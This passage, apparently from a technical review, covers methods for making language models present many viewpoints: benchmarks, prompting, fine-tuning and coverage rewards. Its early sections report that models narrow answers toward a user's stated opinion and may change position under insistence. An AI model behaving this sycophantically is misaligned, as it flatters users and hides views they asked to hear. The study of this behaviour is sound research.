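WildSCOPE contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit communities: AskEconomics, AskPolitics and one where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. PLURALEVAL splits the comments in a thread into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and summarises each group as one reference view. The model then gets a single prompt asking for a number of opinions on the topic, such as ten, and another model judges which reference views the reply contains.

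The researchers picked threads with many contradictory views and added a statement of the user's opinion to the request. Coverage fell, and the missing views were mainly those that opposed the user's. The request explicitly asked for a range of opinions, so stating an opinion can narrow an answer even when the user wants variety.

In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to identify which of two opinions in a thread had received more votes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt contained a belief. The test measures how well the model judges popularity, so the drop in coverage may be larger or smaller. The result still matters for Overton-style answers because a reply that includes estimates of how common each view is could exaggerate support for what the user already thinks.

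The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its errors were lenient ones, in which it accepted opinions on the same topic that made a slightly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency affects all models alike, so the comparisons still hold, which seems reasonable for a drop within the same model. The reference views are a bigger limitation. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its collection process captures. Here those views come from people who post on Reddit, a group with a higher proportion of men than the general population.

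Preference training could cause the narrowing, and the car-free example shows how. If a user begins with "I'm sick of all this traffic" and annotators score replies as that user would, the case for broad expansion now scores 1 point, the other one-sided replies score 0, and the combined reply still scores 0.8. With the same starting probabilities and the same β, the combined reply's probability after training is 1.3% instead of 65%. Preference training would therefore undo the many-sided habit it had produced once annotators could tell what the user wanted to hear.

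Mundada and colleagues didn't compare models before and after post-training, so their evidence doesn't show whether post-training narrows the range of views. A reviewer suggested that comparison, and they left it for future work. Base models might also give narrow answers, since people who state an opinion online often do so among others who share it, and models would learn that pattern in pretraining.

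A better reply to the resident who is sick of traffic could still take their side, as long as it mentioned that a delivery driver or someone who can't walk far might disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls this signalling. It also argues that a model should change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and never because the user insists. A developer can't tell whether a model does either by testing it only on neutrally worded questions, where post-training has already made many-sided answers more common.

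## How far prompting gets without training

The easiest way to improve on what post-training already provides is to ask the model for more views. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as one of the usual ways to make a model Overton-pluralistic, along with filtering its outputs and fine-tuning it. Without changing the model's weights, a developer has four main options, roughly from least to most effort: add an instruction, prescribe a format with one paragraph per side, put worked examples in the prompt, or have several models write answers and another model merge them.

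### A one-sentence instruction

*Modular Pluralism* tested the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives" on several post-trained models, using entailment to measure what share of the relevant values each answer covered. The instruction raised coverage from 21.3% to 31.1% in Llama 3 8B, barely changed it in Gemma 7B (26.5% to 27.9%), and lowered it in Llama 2 7B (16.8% to 13.7%). The prompted answers often followed a rigid "on one hand, on the other, therefore" template. In a reply about car-free streets, that template has no obvious place for exemptions and ends with a verdict the user didn't request.

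These models are old, but small newer ones also gain only modestly from prompting. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, an explicit prompt raised Qwen3-8B's average entailment score from 21.0 to 27.3, far less than their training did. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Qwen3-8B when both had an explicit prompt, but they didn't test GPT-5.4 without one, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from the prompt rather than from being a stronger model.

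### One paragraph per side

A developer can also tell the model exactly where each view should go. The balanced answers in the experiment by Stray and colleagues came from this kind of prompt, though it took three requests to produce each one:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote a 150-word argument for one side of the issue. The prompt told it to state the case as fact, without disclaimers.
2. It wrote a similar argument for the other side.
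3. It received both arguments and merged them into four paragraphs: an opening that addressed the user's question, a shorter version of each argument, and a closing on the trade-offs that took no side.

The two middle paragraphs had to be the same length, and the whole answer was limited to 150 words. The "for" side came first on half of the questions. Writing the arguments separately may have helped, since the model made a full-strength case for each side before compressing it. The experiment didn't include balanced answers written in a single request, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of the format.

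To test the answers, Stray and colleagues needed a definition of political neutrality. They reasoned that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, so a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal measure. They call this maximum equal approval. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' average approval of answer *y*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, *P*, if no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

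$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$$

In practice, researchers can only pick the best of the answers they have tested. Stray and colleagues took ten questions on each of 20 American issues, nearly all from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to strongly charged. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all: a default answer from each of five models, plus a balanced answer and two one-sided answers from GPT-5.4. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and answered seven rating questions about one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The dataset, PARETO, has 208,152 ratings.

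The approval scores are average responses to the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average response was slightly below "agree", which counts as 0.75, not that 68% of people approved.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the best equal-approval answer |
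|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced prompt | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Grok's two scores are as close together as the balanced answer's, but both sides like the balanced answer more. The definition needs the frontier to separate the two, because an answer that both sides hated equally would also meet a test of equal approval alone.

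The fairest test of the prompt is to compare GPT's answers with and without it. The balanced format raised approval among conservatives by 0.08, about a third of a step on the five-point scale, and lowered it among liberals by 0.03. This cut the gap between the two groups from 0.12 to 0.01. The prompt therefore made approval much more even but only slightly higher overall.

Comparisons with the other companies' models are less informative because GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers. Claude's default answers were already closer to even than GPT's, and Claude might have done better or worse than GPT with the same prompt. We also don't know whether a small or cheap model could follow such detailed instructions.

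The balanced answer was the best equal-approval answer on 60% of issues, but this figure is less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer received about 186 evaluations per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equally large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides on a single issue has a margin of error of about 0.09. That is larger than Claude's average gap of 0.06, so chance could easily have changed the winner on some issues.

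### What people disliked about balanced answers

On average, each side's approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for an argument for its own position. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side's view. One participant responded to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

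Better wording is unlikely to satisfy that participant. But people can dislike an answer and still consider it fair. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. Training on approval would therefore push a model to take sides more than training on judgements of fairness would.

About 4% of ratings for the balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers. Stray and colleagues used a GPT model to label the written complaints that came with these low ratings. It labeled 45% of the complaints about balanced answers as mentioning one-sidedness, even though every balanced answer gave both sides equal space. Poor clarity came up in 20% of complaints about balanced answers, compared with 10% for default answers, and false balance in 10%, compared with 6%. The lack of clarity may come partly from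 fitting two arguments, an opening and a closing into 150 words.

Approval was also lower, especially for the default answers, when the user's question was charged, such as "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" However, the participants were reading other people's questions, so the experiment didn't measure how the people who asked them would react.

The format also requires someone to decide what the sides are. PARETO has two sides per issue by design. For issues with more, Stray and colleagues suggest proportionally representative clustering, which chooses *k* positions so that any group with similar views is represented if it makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. In the car-free streets example, 20% of residents want to keep current access. An answer with four positions could leave them out, because it guarantees representation only to groups of 25% or more,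 while an answer with five would have to include them. The number of paragraphs a prompt asks for therefore affects whose views are included, even if the developer chose it only to keep answers short.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like. They add more text to every request than an instruction does; three examples of 150 words each add 450 words. The URIAL prompt's three examples helped the base version of Llama 2, but that test didn't measure how many views the answers covered.

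Adding examples to a prompt can also make results worse. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) gave two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three randomly chosen examples on each of three tasks. On a legal hate speech task, the examples raised the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, from 15.3 to 33.0 for Llama and from 36.8 to 46.3 for Gemma. On a legal misinformation task, they lowered it from 16.1 to 7.4 for Llama and from 12.6 to 5.1 for Gemma. Luo and colleagues suspect that the hate speech examples helped because they contained word patterns that were easy to copy.

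The remaining task was to match survey answers from different countries. Llama's distance from the real distribution of answers hardly changed (0.345 to 0.347, where 0 is a perfect match). Gemma's fell from 0.414 to 0.290, but Gemma also became far worse at identifying the most popular answer.

Luo and colleagues got better results by giving the model feedback from one perspective at a time, collecting a prediction for each, and combining the predictions. This beat a plain prompt on the main measure of all three tasks for both models. In the survey task, for example, the distance fell to 0.245 for Llama and 0.239 for Gemma.

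Choosing a label is very different from writing an answer, so this test is weak evidence about Overton-style answers. Each example in it reflected a single annotator's view, and Luo and colleagues expected the examples to do poorly for that reason. This suggests that someone who wants Overton-style answers should use examples that each contain several views, and probably vary the number of views so that the model doesn't learn to give the same number for every question.

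### Several models with merged outputs

All of these prompts rely on one model to think of the views. *Modular Pluralism* describes a system that gets them from several models instead:

1. The researchers take six copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model, and fine-tune each on text from a different community. The texts come from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media.
2. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment on it.
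3. A larger main model receives the question and all six comments, with an instruction to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages".
4. The main model merges the comments into one answer and can add points of its own.

This leaves the main model unchanged, so the method works even when a company keeps its model's weights secret. It still requires some training, because somebody has to collect the texts and train the community models. If the system underrepresents a community, the developer can train one more small model and add it to the pool.

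On 3,132 situations, the system covered more values than any alternative, including the one-sentence instruction. It beat the best alternative by 27.8% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and by 50.3% with ChatGPT. Its coverage was 38.8% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 31.1% for the instruction, and 37.6% with Gemma 7B, compared with 27.9%. Human annotators and GPT-4 also judged its answers more pluralistic than the prompted ones.

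Part of this gain seems to come from merging several comments rather than from the community models themselves. When the main model chose the most suitable community model and used only its comment, the answers with Llama 3 8B covered 25.9% of values, less than with the one-sentence instruction.

The main model has to be good at summarising. Llama 2 7B covered slightly fewer values with the six comments than without them (15.0% against 16.8%), while the 70B version went from 19.3% to 36.3%. Even capable models lost a lot of material. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected at all in the final answer, according to the entailment test. Comments from the social media models were reflected more often than those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%). A developer who finds a view missing from an answer would therefore need to check whether any community model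 raised it before training another one.

The six community models have 42 billion parameters in total, and they add proportionally more computation when the main model is smaller. *Modular Pluralism* estimates that they add about 10% for GPT-4, whose size is secret, using the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3 model as a stand-in. By the same arithmetic, they would add 525% for Llama 3 8B. Neither figure includes the computation the main model needs to read six comments with every question.

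Stronger models have since made the system less attractive. Fu and colleagues rebuilt it with Qwen3-14B as the main model, and it scored 39.2 on their entailment test, the same as GPT-5.4 with an explicit prompt. On their version of OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and the rebuilt system scored 0.389. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-14B, so a fairer test would give GPT-5.4 the six comments and see whether its coverage rose.

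### A system prompt that applies to everything

Every question in these tests called for several views, but a system prompt also affects responses to requests that don't. Anthropic has published the even-handedness system prompt it uses for Claude on its chat website, and Phan and colleagues tested how it changes responses to requests for one-sided text.

One evaluation used 50 pairs of left-coded and right-coded topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to make matching claims about both topics in a pair, for example to argue that each is wrong. Four kinds of claim and five ways of asking gave 1,000 pairs of requests, and GPT-5.5 judged the replies. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two replies in a pair use equally warm or hostile rhetoric. Helpfulness Consistency is the average of how helpful each reply is on its own, so despite its name,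 it falls if the model becomes less helpful to both sides equally.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The prompt made the replies more balanced but less helpful, by almost the same amount. Many replies that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove this kind of bias, and they report that training a smaller model raised its scores for both balance and helpfulness.

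Their conclusion is reasonable for requests like these, but the result doesn't show that the prompt makes Claude worse at answering contested questions. The judge marks down a reply that hedges or presents both sides when the user asked for an argument against gun control, but a user who asks whether gun control is a good idea may want that kind of reply. The nearly unchanged average also depends on weighting balance and helpfulness equally, which a debate coach and a news website would probably dispute.

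The test does show how hard it is to write one instruction that suits every request. A developer could tell the model to present several views when someone asks a question but argue one side when someone asks for an argument. Some requests, such as "Tell me why gun control is wrong", could be either, and the model would still have to decide which. Phan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's wording, so a more carefully worded prompt might reduce helpfulness less.

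### What a prompt cannot secure

A prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Anthropic adds the system prompt to every conversation on its website, but not to those through its API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. The same model can therefore be more balanced on the website than in an app that uses it. The app's developer can write an instruction about balance, but may have no reason to, and the app's other instructions may interfere with it.

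*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies models that answer policy questions from documents retrieved by a search system. The prompt tells the model to use only those documents, to answer in three to five sentences, and never to say that the documents are insufficient. One version adds an instruction that warns the model the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the best evidence on each side. But if all five documents about car-free streets came from shopkeepers who oppose them, the model couldn't present the residents' case without breaking the rule about sources, and it wouldn't be allowed to tell the reader that something was missing. The developer would have to change the documents, and one condition in the study balances them without adding that instruction.

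Users also write part of the prompt, and if they state a belief, the answer can cover fewer views even when they ask for a range of opinions.

A prompt also can't guarantee that a missing view will appear. Majer and colleagues point out that a model may lack a rare perspective altogether or may have learned it but fail to express it. A prompt can help the model express a perspective it has learned. If the model lacks the perspective, asking for "all the main views" will only produce the ones it has learned, presented as if they were the full range.

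*Modular Pluralism* provides some evidence that outside sources can fill such gaps. When the researchers added community models trained on texts about the cultures of different continents, coverage with ChatGPT as the main model rose from 29.0% to 37.8%. The cultural models alone reached 25.8%, so the two groups of models seem to have contributed different values, although some of the gain may come from having more comments to draw on.

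A developer who knows which view is missing can test whether the model is able to present it by asking the model to argue for it. If the model makes a case for exempting delivery vans that a van driver would accept, an instruction that names the view may be enough. If it produces a caricature, the developer can put the drivers' own arguments in the prompt. But the developer has to do this for each question, and it doesn't help with views that the model doesn't bring up and the developer hasn't thought of.

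## Supervised fine-tuning on answers that present several views

A developer who uses an instruction to get answers that present several views has to send it with every question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on contested questions, each paired with an answer of this kind, can train the model to answer this way without the instruction.

For a question *x* and an example answer made of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss that training tries to lower is

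$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A token adds 3.0 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 5%, but only 0.1 if the probability was 90%. Developers can leave the question's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), a study of small models trained to argue about science, does this.

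### What the loss teaches

The loss over many examples is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 80% of the example answers about car-free streets mention exemptions, a model that fits them perfectly mentions exemptions 80% of the time. Preference training can make a model give a slightly preferred answer almost every time, but SFT reproduces the proportions in the data, including the share of answers that omit a view.

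The formula does not measure coverage. Suppose an example answer follows its second view with a sentence that begins "Others would keep access as it is". One model gives "Others" a probability of 20% because it usually skips to the conclusion after two views. A second model also gives it 20%, but because it usually introduces the third view with "Some". The word adds 1.6 to the loss for both models, although only the first usually omits the view.

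SFT is better suited to teaching form and tone. Every example can attribute each view to the people who hold it, give their reasons and end without a verdict, but only a few examples cover the views on a given topic, such as car-free streets. A model can therefore learn the pattern without learning much about what people think. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* reports a similar problem in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. SFT on another model's reasoning taught them a consistent structure, but the reasoning tended to be shallow and to generalise poorly. In the same way, a model trained on Overton-style answers could write "Some people... Others..." about everything but describe the views in little detail.

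The model also has to learn when to give several views. It can't learn this from contested questions alone, because a model that always gives several views would fit that data perfectly. The training data also needs questions with one correct answer, such as how many cars used a street last year, and requests for one-sided text, such as a campaign leaflet.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) shows that ordinary post-training can teach the distinction in an easy case. Given the words "Abortion access in America should be", a base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained version called the topic complex and began to summarise the arguments. On a prompt about steak, both models gave similar cooking advice. Abortion and steak are easy to tell apart, so a political question with a factual answer would be a harder test.

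### Making the examples

*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google made such a dataset by hand. The team started with 89 topics from existing lists of controversies, and excluded topics with a scientific consensus and topics that call some people's dignity into question.

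Some of the questions were neutral, while others were leading, such as "We should never lower the drinking age, don't you think?" The answer to that question still gave both sides. Examples like this teach the model to keep presenting several views when a user reveals a belief.

Four writers then researched the topics, and some contacted friends or relatives with radically different opinions. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) used a quicker method, copying the arguments from ProCon, a website that lists points for and against. Each side of a topic had between 2 and 23 arguments, with a median of 4. Such a list makes it easy to check whether an answer has missed an argument, but it covers only two sides.

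Hoffmann and colleagues limited answers to one or two paragraphs to make them easier to read, though this made them less complete. They mostly followed Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but gave widespread moral positions the same standing as peer-reviewed studies. A model trained on these answers learns both the length limit and this treatment of moral positions.

Usually two colleagues checked each draft for missing arguments and loaded wording. The team dropped answers that still weren't approved after repeated revision. This happened more often on topics the writer felt strongly about. Dropping these answers saved time, but it may have removed some of the questions on which a model most needs a good example.

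Finally, three to five annotators scored each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5. Only the 132 of the 300 answers that averaged at least 4 went into SFT. The filter removed 40 answers that were neutral but could have been better written, and 128 that weren't neutral, many of them one-sided on purpose for use in other kinds of training. The filter did not check for a full range of views. For example, the answer about the drinking age scored 4 and opens by saying there are "two main points of view". A developer who wants more than two would also have to compare each answer with a list of reference views.

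### Training on a prompted model's answers

Writing by hand is slow. Hoffmann's team needed one to two hours for the first drafts of three neutral answers. A developer can instead have a model write the examples. In prompt distillation, a teacher model answers each question with an instruction *c*, such as "set out the main views on this", and a student model trains on the same questions and answers without the instruction:

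$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,\,x)}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The teacher, π_T, can be a larger model or the same model as the student. The loss is lowest when the student, given only the question, answers exactly as the teacher does when given the question and the instruction.

The main benefit is that the student learns to give several views without an instruction. It can also take less compute to run. The saving is small if the teacher's instruction is one sentence long, but larger if the prompting method takes several steps. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, each 150-word balanced answer took three requests and about 450 words of generated text. A student trained on the final answers would write only the 150 words.

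Distillation can't add views that the teacher never gives, but it can make the student mention rare ones more often. If the teacher mentions disabled drivers in 10% of its answers about car-free streets, a developer who samples ten answers has a 65% chance of getting at least one that mentions them. Training the student on only the fullest answers would then make it more thorough than the teacher usually is.

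A second limit is that the student must generate the views from its own weights when a question falls outside the training data. A small student may therefore copy a large teacher's style without having the teacher's knowledge.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, provide evidence that filtering helps. They prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, to write statements that a group with different opinions might agree on, then fine-tuned it on 1,525 highly rated ones. The fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one, and a second round with 2,355 statements improved it again. However, they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to learn to work without it. A consensus statement also has a different purpose from an Overton-style answer, since it is meant to express shared views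 and can leave out disagreements.

The teacher may miss some views, so a developer can give it a list of reference views before it writes, as Fu and colleagues do in the first stage of their training. The teacher then only has to explain and combine them. If the list includes delivery drivers, they appear in the example even if the teacher would have left them out. The student isn't given the list, so it has to learn to produce those views from the question alone. With enough examples about transport, it might learn to consider deliveries and disabled access on a new transport question.

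If the student doesn't know the views in the examples, this method may teach it to write text that only sounds like a view, which would lower validity. Good sources for the examples don't prevent this. Hoffmann and colleagues had reliable sources for the supporting details in their training answers, but they warn that such a small dataset is unlikely to stop a model from making things up.

### Tests against a prompt on the same model

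The experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is also the most direct test of whether SFT adds anything to an instruction. They used PaLM 2, a Google model, with and without a 43-word instruction to represent all significant views fairly and proportionately. They fine-tuned it on the 132 answers with full SFT, which changes all the weights, and separately with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, about 6 million here.

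The test had 1,190 questions, made by putting the 89 training topics and 30 new ones into ten templates. Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral, and it agreed with human labels 95% of the time on the original dataset. Other automated raters looked for supporting details and oversimplification. All figures are percentages of answers:

| PaLM 2 version | Neutral, training topics | Neutral, new topics | Supporting details, new topics | Oversimplified, new topics |
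|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 27.0 |
| Untrained, with instruction | 80.6 | 79.7 | 30.7 | 57.0 |
| LoRA SFT | 91.8 | 90.0 | 61.0 | 31.7 |
| LoRA SFT, with instruction | 96.9 | 97.7 | 66.0 | 31.3 |
| Full SFT | 89.9 | 87.3 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Full SFT, with instruction | 94.9 | 92.3 | 53.7 | 53.3 |

On new topics, the instruction alone improved neutrality almost four-fifths as much as LoRA SFT did. But with the instruction, far fewer answers contained supporting details, and twice as many oversimplified the issue. LoRA SFT made the answers more neutral without losing detail, and adding the instruction to the fine-tuned model brought a further gain. Examples can show how much detail a good answer contains, which the instruction didn't mention.

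With so few examples, full SFT generalised less well than training fewer weights. Without the instruction, 78.1% of the full SFT model's answers on the training topics had supporting details, compared with 57.7% on new topics.

The ten-point lead of LoRA SFT over the instruction may overstate the benefit of training, because it could come entirely from the three of ten templates (30% of the test) that ask for arguments on one side only. One question was "I oppose online anonymity. Can you give me some arguments against?" With the instruction, untrained PaLM 2 gave only arguments against anonymity. The LoRA model, also with the instruction, gave arguments against it and then arguments for it. The second answer is neutral by the test's standard, but someone preparing for a debate might well prefer the first.

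All the training and test questions were about controversial topics, so the experiment also can't show whether the fine-tuned model would start giving several views on uncontroversial questions, such as how to cook a steak. An answer with two sides can count as neutral, so a higher score doesn't mean that more answers contained a third view.

Few studies make a clean comparison like this one. Fu and colleagues start with SFT but report no results for the model before reinforcement learning. Phan and colleagues compare a prompted Claude with a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, so they compare two different models and test reinforcement learning instead of SFT. PaLM 2 is also old, and a current model would probably follow the same instruction better, so SFT would improve its answers less.

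For steerable pluralism, the evidence favours SFT more clearly. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked models to choose the answer that fitted a stated value or demographic group. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 3 8B was right 62.4% of the time on moral scenarios and 53.5% on survey questions. After SFT to choose an answer directly, it scored 77.1% and 67.7%, slightly above a prompted GPT-4.1. SFT gave Qwen2.5 7B similar gains.

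Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to write an explanation before choosing. Human-written explanations raised accuracy on the moral scenarios slightly above direct SFT. Those written by GPT-4.1 Mini lowered accuracy on both tasks, even though it was given the right answer whenever its first attempt was wrong. A teacher model that is given the reference views may therefore still write poor training answers, though this evidence comes from choosing an option, which is much simpler than setting out several views.

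### Training on one-sided answers

One-sided text is easier to find than balanced text, so some researchers have tried fine-tuning models on it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado used SFT to make three models from GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT were trained on partisan magazines, books and model-written answers. DepolarizingGPT was trained to integrate left and right perspectives, using a think tank's publications and answers that GPT-3.5 wrote based on the think tank's principles. On political orientation tests, the first two models moved to their intended sides and DepolarizingGPT landed near the centre. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado found that the two partisan models' policy recommendations also mostly matched their intended sides.

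These tests make a model choose from fixed answers, so they can't show whether DepolarizingGPT presents several views when it writes freely. Rozado also notes that a central score can come from consistently moderate answers or from opposing ones that cancel out. The study didn't test whether instructing GPT-3.5 would have worked as well.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained one model on labelled examples from both sides. The method is meant for cases where a developer knows the training data is biased but can't replace it. If a label describes the bias in each example, the model may learn to associate the bias with that label and behave better when given a different label.

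They generated 3,240 pairs of prompts, each with a progressive and a conservative version of the same request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. A progressive request got a strong answer under a progressive profile and a weak one under a conservative profile, and the reverse held for conservative requests. After setting aside 90 pairs, they used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three ways:

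- The baseline saw the answers without labels.
- The labelled model saw each answer with a description of the profile behind it.
- The shuffled model saw the same labels attached to answers at random, to check whether extra text in the prompt was enough to make a difference.

At deployment, the labelled model received a label not used in training, "UNBIASED", with a description that specified equal rigour for all political perspectives. Harris and colleagues tested the models for even treatment on Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

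| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, with the "UNBIASED" instruction | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Baseline | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The model trained with correct labels was 15 points more even-handed than the baseline and hedged more equally on the two sides. Shuffled labels made no difference compared with the baseline, so the model must have used the content of the labels.

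But the original model with the same instruction did better still. Fine-tuning on biased answers lowered the baseline's score by 32 points, and the labels recovered just under half of that loss. The original model refused more often, and a judge might count two matching refusals as even treatment. Even if every refusal was part of such a pair, and those pairs were not counted as successes, the original model would still score 73%. Harris and colleagues caution that the judge may favour answers that resemble those of a related Claude model, but that would have helped the fine-tuned models, which learned from Claude's answers.

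A developer who only wants even treatment would therefore do better to give this model the instruction and skip the biased data. The labels make more sense when the data is needed for another purpose, such as teaching a model the style of a newspaper with a strong editorial line. None of the three models was trained on balanced answers, so the experiment does not show whether such training would have worked better than the instruction.

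## Reinforcement learning with a reward for covering more views

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for covering more views. The model writes several answers to a question, software counts the reference views in each, and training makes the answers that cover more of them more likely. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of answers with several views, but its loss doesn't measure how many views the model's own answers cover.

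Fu and colleagues built OP-GRPO on this idea, and their paper has the main comparison of such training with prompting. There is little other work to compare it with. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work up to October 2026 and found only four eligible papers on Overton pluralism, including this one.

### A first stage that teaches the format

The training data, OP-V2, is a cleaned version of ValuePrism, which pairs social situations with the values, rights and duties that bear on them. Each value, right or duty is a reference view. Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to write about 16,000 example answers from these reference views, each in two parts. The first part lists the "core perspectives", one sentence per view, in the form "In the perspective of [name], [explanation]". The second part is a summary in ordinary prose for the reader. For car-free streets, one of the listed perspectives might be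 "In the perspective of public safety, fewer cars may mean fewer accidents."

SFT on these answers makes many-sided replies common enough for reinforcement learning to work on. It also teaches the model to present views in a consistent format. Software can match views more reliably in that format than in a mix of bullet points and loose prose, which makes the reward less noisy.

### Matching generated views with reference views

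To score an answer, the software has to decide whether a sentence by the model expresses the same view as a reference sentence. Fu and colleagues use SBERT, a kind of small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *p* and *q*, measures their similarity:

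$$\text{similarity}(p,q)=\frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k q_k^2}}$$

An off-the-shelf SBERT model can rate two different views as similar just because they concern the same topic. Fu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one on 15,328 triplets, each made of a view, a redundant version of it and a different view of the same situation. They trained the model, called OP-SBERT, to rate the view as more similar to its redundant version than to the different view. Two views count as a match only if their similarity is at least 0.70. The software also replaces frequent words from the question with placeholders, so that two sentences don't look alike just because both mention car-free streets, for example.

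The matching is one-to-one. Suppose that the reference views on car-free streets concern safety, exemptions and shops, and that a model writes three sentences with these invented similarities:

| Generated sentence | Safety | Exemptions | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing streets protects children from traffic." | **0.86** | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| "Fewer cars would mean fewer accidents." | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
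| "Disabled drivers still need access." | 0.35 | **0.78** | 0.42 |

Mutual-best greedy matching (MBGM) pairs the sentence and reference view with the highest similarity, 0.86, and removes both. It then does the same for the highest remaining similarity, 0.78. The only view left for the sentence about accidents is the one about shops, and their similarity of 0.33 is too low for a match, so coverage is 2/3. If each sentence instead took the reference view most similar to it, all three would find a match, but two of them would match the view about safety.

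Fu and colleagues tested the matcher on hand-written paraphrases of reference views, and counted a case as correct only if the matcher paired every paraphrase with its original. OP-SBERT with MBGM got 94% of cases right. The same SBERT model before fine-tuning got 91% with MBGM and 73% without it. Qwen3-8B, the best language model they tried as a judge, got 82%. It took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 0.12 seconds for OP-SBERT, and speed matters because training has to score many answers.

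The 94% figure probably slightly overstates the accuracy, because Fu and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold by its accuracy on this same test, and because paraphrases of a reference view are easier to match than text a model writes on its own. When there were at least as many generated sentences as reference views, accuracy was 87%.

### The three rewards

For an answer with *K* generated views, of which *u* are distinct, and a question with *m* reference views, the two main quantities are:

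$$r_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\text{number of matched reference views}}{m},\qquad r_{\text{uniq}}=\frac{u}{K}$$

A third reward, for format, is worth up to 0.2. Half of that is for marking the two parts of the answer correctly. The rest is for writing each view in the fixed form and for using the names of the views again in the summary. Near-duplicate lines cost 0.2, although the format reward can't fall below zero. The total is:

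$$R=1.5\,r_{\text{cov}}+0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

If an answer matches three of five reference views, gives six views, five of them distinct, and follows the format perfectly, its reward is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.83 + 0.2 = 1.35. This assumes that the repeated view is worded differently enough to avoid the penalty for near-duplicates.

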